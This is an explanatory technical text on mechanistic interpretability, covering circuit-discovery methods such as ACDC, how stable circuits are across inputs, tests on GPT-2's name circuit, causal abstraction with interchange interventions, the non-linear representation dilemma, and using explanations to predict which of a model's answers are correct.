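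When there are too many inputs to try them all, a developer can look for inputs on which the possible methods disagree. This requires some idea of what the methods might be. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues chose their new strings to separate counting from nesting, and hadn't expected the first-symbol rule. The 18 networks that used it were right about 55% of the time when scored by the nesting rule, because about 55% of the new strings began with a closing bracket. Someone who saw only that score could have concluded that the networks had partly learned the nesting rule. The researchers discovered the networks' shared rule only when they compared their answers string by string.

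## Do different circuits inside one network mean different computations?

The networks that matched brackets by different methods came from separate training runs. Researchers also find different circuits inside a single network when they use different inputs. A circuit is what remains after a search has removed most of the network. Two circuits may differ only because the search happened to keep different parts, so different circuits don't prove that the network handles those inputs with different mechanisms.

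### How a search finds a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, working back from the output one group of heads at a time. ACDC, a method from 2023, automates this. It takes pairs of prompts, a normal one and a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the answer. It starts with every connection in the network and goes through them from the output back to the input, replacing the value that each one carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. If $C$ is the set of connections still in place, and $D(C)$ measures how far its predictions are from those of the full network, ACDC permanently removes connection $e$ when

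$$D(C \setminus e) - D(C) < \tau.$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once, average the estimates over all the prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages.

The order in which ACDC tests connections matters when some of them are redundant. Suppose that either of two connections can deliver Mary's name. ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still delivers the name, and then keeps the other because it is now essential. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 appeared in all of them. A gradient-based method also selected different connections when the researchers changed the names in the prompts.

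Averaging over prompts can have the opposite effect and merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B two unrelated tasks. One was addition, and the other was to remember which object was in which box. They scored each circuit by

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

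where $m$ is the right answer's lead over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection corrupted. A score of 1 matches the full model.

| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, so its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms.

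Even prompts for the same task may not share a circuit. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions, such as sentences with two people and with three. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other version, and in 7 pairs neither did. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used to recall the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth. One-way transfer is ambiguous, since one version's mechanism may contain the other's.

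### Rare words and common words

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were. Each prompt had five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the sixth word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on the Pythia models' training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three fresh samples per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

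The circuits initially appeared specialised. In every model above 70 million parameters, the circuits for the rarest band of words were larger than those for the most common band. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands answered 92.1% of prompts with common words correctly, while circuits from the two more common bands answered only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words correctly.

But ACDC's circuits also varied a lot within a band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap between two circuits (the connections in both divided by the connections in either) was 0.385 when they came from fresh samples of the same band and 0.366 when they came from different bands. So frequency explained very little of the difference between circuits.

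To test whether that small amount mattered, the researchers started from a strict core, the connections that appeared in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this core alone got 12% of prompts right. Adding the connections specific to one band raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other bands. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. So connections that seemed to be for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the other models, adding a band's connections helped the other bands 81% to 96% as much as it helped that band. Roughly nine in ten of the band-specific connections appeared in only one of the three samples for their band.

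A looser core, made up of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in models above 70 million parameters. The smallest model did the task too poorly for a reliable estimate. Even the strict core contained most of the heads known to copy sequences, including induction heads.

The one clear effect of frequency was that the models settled on the right word later when it was rare, about 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The cause of this delay is still unclear.

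### Would the test notice two mechanisms?

To check that the method does not always report a single mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the network had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating feed-forward layers damaged only the memorised answers, so these six clearly had two mechanisms.

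The researchers then ran the same circuit search on these six networks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule got 99.9% of its own prompts right but only 57.7% of the other rule's, not far above the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the two rules' answers. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

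This control involves about as large a difference as a transformer allows, so the method might still miss smaller differences. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all token positions together. It would not distinguish two mechanisms that used the same connections at different positions, or that sent different features through the same head. The smallest advantage the copying test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

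Connections specific to a band helped that band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than they helped the others. The researchers attribute this small advantage to the use of values from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. Its disappearance is weak evidence in the three largest models, because with zeros the added connections raised accuracy by less than half a point, which left almost nothing to compare. With average values, the advantage in Pythia-1.4B was larger, at 14.1 points against 9.3, but not statistically significant.

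A second task, in which the same models chose between "is" and "are" for rare and common subjects, gave a similar result. Band-specific connections were 94% to 99% as helpful to other bands as to their own. The advantage for a circuit's own band was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M, where it was 1.9 points. All of this evidence comes from one family of models and two simple tasks in which only word frequency varied.

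### Connections that the search had removed

A common but looser way of testing circuits would have hidden much of this. It keeps all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection selected by the search, whereas the strict test keeps only the selected connections.

In Pythia-1.4B, the input, the 384 attention heads and the 24 feed-forward layers have 80,581 outgoing connections, or 197 each on average. Selecting one connection can therefore bring back hundreds that the search had removed. The looser test inflated the accuracy of this model's strict core by 85 percentage points, from 12% to about 97%, compared with 22 points in Pythia-70M. It also gives identical results for any two circuits that send information from the same components, so it can't show whether their different connections matter.

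### Both names appear twice

Circuits with the same components can also do something that their accepted description rules out. Researchers often summarise GPT-2 small's name circuit as a three-step algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tests the circuit on sentences that mention Mary again, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. In a harder version, Mary occurs three times.

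The table shows how far the logit for Mary exceeded the logit for John.

| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit alone | Extended circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model still favours Mary, and the difference of 2.12 makes her about eight times as probable as John. The original circuit does better than the full model because of how experimenters test it. They replace everything outside the circuit with averages. In the original sentences only John's name repeats, so the circuit's path to the heads that detect repetition starts only at the second "John". On the new sentences those heads can't detect the second "Mary", and the circuit keeps suppressing John. It gets the right answer by a route that the full model doesn't follow.

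The researchers then searched for circuits on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 connections for each additional "Mary". These extended circuits reproduced 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. In the full model, some of the heads that suppress a name divide their attention between Mary and John, while others still attend mostly to John. The order of the names also matters. With both names repeated, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. One early head tends to attend to whichever name came first.

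A circuit is a set of parts, and an algorithm is a claim about what those parts compute, so one circuit can fit more than one algorithm. The 26 heads, for example, are compatible with both "discard any repeated name" and "suppress repeated names, some more than others." These algorithms give the same answer when only one name repeats, so telling them apart requires sentences with two repeated names.

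The same head can also respond to different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits for one prompt at a time and looks for the signals from earlier components that made each head attend where it did. GPT-2's circuits for the name task formed clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. When models did the task in four languages, they reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language.

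### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to describe the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

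Starting from an algorithm didn't produce a single answer either. One can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold their intermediate results. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit descriptions grew from 38 to 910,000.

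Many different circuits can count as valid explanations of how a network computes XOR, because XOR has only four basic inputs and a circuit needs to get only those right. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a set of connections that could do the name task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the two sets combined.

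The researchers conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active during normal operation. But a set of connections that can do the task alone isn't necessarily doing it in the intact network, and their own results cast some doubt on the conclusion. When they removed the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with the second set.

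Their smallest circuit is another example. Its three connections run from the input through the first feed-forward layer and a single head to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of a name they attend to. Since the circuit supplies nothing to the head's queries and keys, the head must spread its attention evenly. The head probably lowers John's logit more than Mary's because John occurs twice. If so, the circuit would not favor Mary when both names occur twice, whereas the full model still does.

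Some of this variety comes from using a loose test for what counts as a circuit. With another search method, the overlap between the two least similar circuits was 0.064 when circuits only had to pick the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match all of the model's predicted probabilities.

### Stable circuits and correct answers

Sun scores every connection by how much the model's error increases on average when he ablates it, rather than choosing which connections to keep or remove. He then ranks the connections by score for each kind of input. If the rankings for two kinds of input are strongly correlated, he calls the circuit *stable* between them.

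He sorted sums into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and ranked the connections of Gemma 2 2B for each kind. With a correlation cut-off of 0.6, the 64 kinds formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. A model that had fully learned that $a + b = b + a$ should do equally well on both orders.

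A model should sometimes use different circuits when its input changes. Parentheses can change the value of a logical expression that contains both "not" and "and". When they were added to such expressions, another small model, phi-1.5, used different circuits and maintained its accuracy. Parentheses never change the value of an expression that contains only "not", but adding them still changed the rankings in phi-1.5 and reduced its performance by 40%.

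These are correlations from a few models. Sun acknowledges that different circuits may implement the same algorithm, but argues that duplicate circuits are undesirable because simpler models should generalise better. That preference is reasonable, but a model with separate circuits for a + b and b + a could still get both right. An unstable circuit is a good reason to test a model on the inputs where the circuit changes, but it doesn't show whether the model gets those inputs right.

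### How much weight overlap can bear

The overlap between circuits from two conditions is hard to interpret without a baseline from repeated searches on the same kind of input. In Pythia-1.4B, repeated searches gave an overlap of 0.385, so an overlap of 0.4 between two conditions would be normal. In the tiny two-rule networks, repeated searches gave 0.789, so an overlap of 0.4 would suggest two mechanisms.

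Failure to transfer is stronger evidence of different computations, because it concerns what the circuits do. But a circuit can also fail on new inputs because the search removed connections that matter only for those inputs. This may be why Pythia-1.4B's circuits for common words, which were smaller, did worse on rare words.

High overlap is evidence that two inputs use the same parts, but not that those parts compute the same thing on both. To test this, researchers need inputs on which the possible algorithms give different answers, like the sentences that mention Mary twice.

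De Varda and colleagues found an overlap of 0.145 between the units used for sums in digits and those used for sums in English words. This figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the units used for two samples of sums in digits would overlap. Their finding that models rarely solved a sum in words without engaging the digit circuit is more informative, because it connects the circuit to the models' answers.

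## For which inputs does an explanation of a network hold?

Because overlapping circuits can compute different things, researchers also need a way to test which algorithm a network follows. If an algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the network. This correspondence can hold for only some inputs, even when the network gets all of them right.

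### Swapping one sum for another

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce the idea with a network that adds three digits. It might compute $(a+b)+c$, storing the sum of the first two digits, $S$, at some location $L$. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. The experimenter then runs it on 1, 2, 3 again, with the value at $L$ replaced by its value from 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, this changes $S$ from 3 to 9, so the output should change from 6 to

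$$(4+5)+3 = 12.$$

This kind of swap is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with an exact prediction of the result. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but the network would also output 12 if $L$ held $b+c$, because $1+(5+6)=12$. With a swap from 4, 6, 9, the two possibilities predict different outputs. The table shows what the network would output on 1, 2, 3 after each swap.

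| What $L$ holds | Swap from 4, 5, 6 | Swap from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 13 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 10 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Since one swap proves little, experimenters try many. Let $N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$ be the network's output on $x$ when the value at $L$ comes from $x'$, and let $A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)$ be the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which they agree:

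$$\text{IIA}(P) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (x, x') \text{ in } P \text{ with } N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)}{\text{number of pairs in } P}.$$

If the network and the algorithm agree on every pair of inputs for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so an experimenter could try them all. Most tasks have far too many inputs for that, and trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the formal theory, measures how closely an algorithm fits by the share of pairs on which the two agree.

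Swaps are a stricter test than probes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues also studied a version of the language model BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Probes could detect the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps succeeded at only a few. At the other locations, the information was present but the network apparently didn't use it.

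### One score, many sets of inputs

The $P$ in the formula is easy to overlook when a paper reports a single percentage. Suppose an explanation is right on every swap in one region of inputs and on 20% of swaps in another. If the weak region supplies 10% of the swaps, the score is

$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 92\%.$$

If it supplies 60%, the score is

$$0.4 \times 100\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 52\%.$$

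The network and the explanation are the same in both cases. A reader who saw only one of these figures might accept the explanation at 92% or reject it at 52%, without learning that it is perfect in one region and poor in the other.

Each swap uses two inputs, so a region's share of the swaps also differs from its share of the inputs. An explanation that works only for swaps within one half of the inputs scores 25%. An explanation that works for swaps within each half, but never for swaps between the halves, scores 50%.

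Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for such regions in 2021. They took 1,000 examples that the network got right, tried all the swaps between them, and searched for the largest group in which every swap succeeded. They required each group to contain at least one swap that should change the answer, since a network can pass other swaps without using the swapped value. For almost every part of the proposed algorithm, they found a sizeable group in BERT. The groups were much smaller in an LSTM, which got 46% of the test examples right, compared with BERT's 88%. The researchers claimed their explanation only for the inputs in those groups.

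### Dividing the inputs

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned this search into a method with four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model gets right, so that a failed swap counts against the explanation and not against the model.
2. Find a location in the network that matches a variable of the proposed algorithm.
3. Try swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs. Link two inputs if the swaps succeed in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
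4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They first tried the method on a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to compute "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They began with a deliberately crude explanation whose only variable was the final answer. At one location, the interchange accuracy was about 78%. The method divided the inputs by whether "$p$ and $q$" was true. When "$p$ and $q$" is false, the answer is $r$, so a location that holds only $r$ seems to hold the answer.

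The score of 78% is close to what such a location should produce. Each of $p$, $q$ and $r$ is true half the time, so "$p$ and $q$" is true for a quarter of the inputs. If the location holds only $r$, every swap within a group succeeds. Swaps between the groups make up 3/8 of the total, and they succeed only when $r$ is true in the input that supplies the value. The expected score is

$$\frac{5}{8} \times 1 + \frac{3}{8} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{13}{16} \approx 81\%.$$

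Li, Tan and colleagues then split the answer into two variables, "$p$ and $q$" and $r$, and repeated the method on the first. This recovered the whole algorithm. They concluded that the model doesn't compute "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)". Testing the model's outputs could not have shown this, because that formula and the recovered algorithm give the same answer for every possible input.

In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then said who had filled a particular container. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs had a link. The explanation worked well when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, and poorly for the six in between. If the questions were spread evenly over the list, those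 four positions accounted for 40% of the inputs, but only 16% of the pairs had both inputs in them, which partly explains the low overall figure.

A classifier that used only a statement's position in the list picked out a region in which 90% of swaps succeeded. For a classifier that used features of the model's internal values, the figure was 98%. The researchers had kept only correct answers, and the model was right more than 98% of the time. The model must therefore use some other method, at least partly, to find the name when the statement is in the middle of the list.

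Their third experiment shows that a high score within a region can also be uninformative. Llama-3.1-8B had to name the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3% of swaps succeeded overall, but about 98% did within the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. A swap between London and Chicago should leave the answer as "English", so it would succeed even if the location had nothing to do with language. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the location separates a few major languages without representing language in general. Similarly, in the logic task, when "$p$ and $q$" is true for both inputs, the answer is true whatever $r$ is, so the swap can't fail. A high score within a region is good evidence for an explanation only if many of the region's swaps should change the answer, as they do when Gemma has to retrieve a different name.

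The method needs a proposed explanation to start from, and these experiments mostly tested explanations with a single variable. The researchers tested their classifiers on new inputs of the same kind as the sample, so the predicted regions could be wrong for inputs unlike the sample.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the networks' internal values, for example by keeping only the most important directions. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar inputs than on new kinds of input. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs, and sometimes the simplified version did better. A simplification can discard something that matters only on new inputs, such as the attention patterns that many bracket-matching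 networks hardly needed on familiar strings.

### Any algorithm, given enough freedom

A high score also depends on how freely the experimenter may define the "value at a location". In early experiments, this was the output of particular units. But networks often spread a variable over many units, so later experiments first rotate the activation vector to gather the variable into a few coordinates. They swap those coordinates and rotate back. A training procedure searches for the rotation that makes the most swaps succeed. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations for the two inputs, and $\phi$ is the mapping, the network continues from

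$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) \text{ with the coordinates for } S \text{ taken from } \phi(h')\big).$$

A rotation is a linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, *every* algorithm for a task fits *every* network that performs the task, with an interchange accuracy of 100%. The theorem has five assumptions:

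- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The first four are fairly mild for large networks. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold in an untrained transformer if one ignores rounding.

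The proof works because a sufficiently complex mapping can do the computation itself. Since the activations identify the input, $\phi$ can read 1, 2, 3 from them, compute any intermediate result in the algorithm, and store it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ selects activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. In the adding network, one mapping could make $a+b$ appear at $L$ and another could make $b+c$ appear there. The perfect score would then be due to the mapping and would not show how the network adds.

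Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The formulas "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)" and "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)" always have the same value but different intermediate results. They trained one small network to use the first formula and another to use the second. With linear mappings, the formula a network had learned scored about 100% in the second layer, while the other formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second network. With non-linear mappings, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the researchers could no longer tell from the score which one a network used.

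They also tested untrained networks, which have random weights and can't do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the two vectors within a pair were equal in both pairs or in neither. The most complex mappings reached over 80% on untrained networks, where guessing would give about 50%. On the task with two names that researchers often use to study GPT-2, non-linear mappings fitted a simple algorithm to untrained Pythia models almost perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network gets the task right.

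The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that training can find it. For one algorithm in the task with pairs of vectors, even the non-linear mappings scored about 50% on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, presumably by memorising them.

The non-linear mapping for an untrained language model, Pythia-410M, also failed on new inputs. It worked in the main experiments on names, where the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. It no longer worked when the researchers tested it on completely different names. For the trained model, the non-linear mapping still worked perfectly on the new names, and a linear mapping worked reasonably well. A mapping learned from some names could work for others only in the trained model, because only that model had a mechanism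 that treated all names alike.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) replies to the theorem. Geiger and Icard also helped develop the swap test. The paper accepts the result and even grants that a network *implements* every algorithm that some mapping can fit to it. Such a mapping would, at least in principle, let an experimenter control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms. But the paper denies that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation.

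Geiger, Harding and Icard think people usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs, and rarely want only to explain answers they have already seen. An algorithm helps with prediction only if the network stores the algorithm's variables in a way that the network itself can extend to new inputs. A mapping that is foreign to how the network works gives no reason to expect this, so Geiger, Harding and Icard would restrict the mappings when the purpose is prediction.

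They give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike. The child might compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then compare the two results. If so, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent "the same" did so only for a narrower range of inputs.

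Restricting mappings to linear ones is plausible because later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this restriction. As Pythia-410M learned the task with names, the linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while a complex mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. But the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear mapping can do some of the task itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task.

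The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutter and colleagues also think that generalisation should be central to judging an explanation, and their test with new names is one way to check it. That test supports the explanation for sentences with unfamiliar names, but it would take a separate test to show whether the explanation also holds when both names occur twice.

### Predicting which answers are right

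Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that explanations can be useful on unfamiliar inputs. Using only linear mappings, they used explanations to predict which of a model's answers were correct. Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests the algorithm's variables with swaps.

In the task with two names, the algorithm's key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose that the model reads a sentence with names from another language and answers with the first one. The experimenter takes the variable's value from this run and puts it into the model's run on a familiar sentence. If the variable has its usual role, the model should now give the first name in the familiar sentence. The experimenter repeats this with $k$ familiar sentences, and the share of swaps that turn out as predicted is the new answer's score:

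$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\text{number of swaps with the predicted output}}{k}.$$

The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer for the new sentence. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly, or that it reached its answer in another way.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each altered in two ways that made the model less accurate. For one alteration of each task, the table compares counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence (the best of four versions) and with a probe on the prompt's last token, trained to predict directly whether the answer is correct. Each figure is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

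| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy | Simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Choosing between two names, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
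| Following an instruction, increased length | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten alterations. The probe scored higher on familiar price questions (0.955 against 0.907), but when the currency changed, its score fell to 0.627, while the simulation's fell only to 0.856. Anyone choosing between them by their scores on familiar questions would have picked the method that did worse when the currency changed. Huang and colleagues found that many internal features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but very few still did on altered ones. Those few tended to be features the model used to produce its answer.

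The method depends on already knowing at least part of the algorithm. The exam questions cover subjects from law to algebra and have little in common except their format. The known algorithm is therefore very incomplete, so the method predicted correctness only slightly better than the model's confidence did. High interchange accuracy didn't guarantee good predictions. Some values in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed them properly whether or not its final answer was right.

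Even where the method worked well, at 0.856, it ranked a wrong answer about prices above a correct one roughly one time in seven. It can also give a low score to a correct answer that the model reached by a different mechanism, and Gemma seems to use a different mechanism for statements in the middle of a list.
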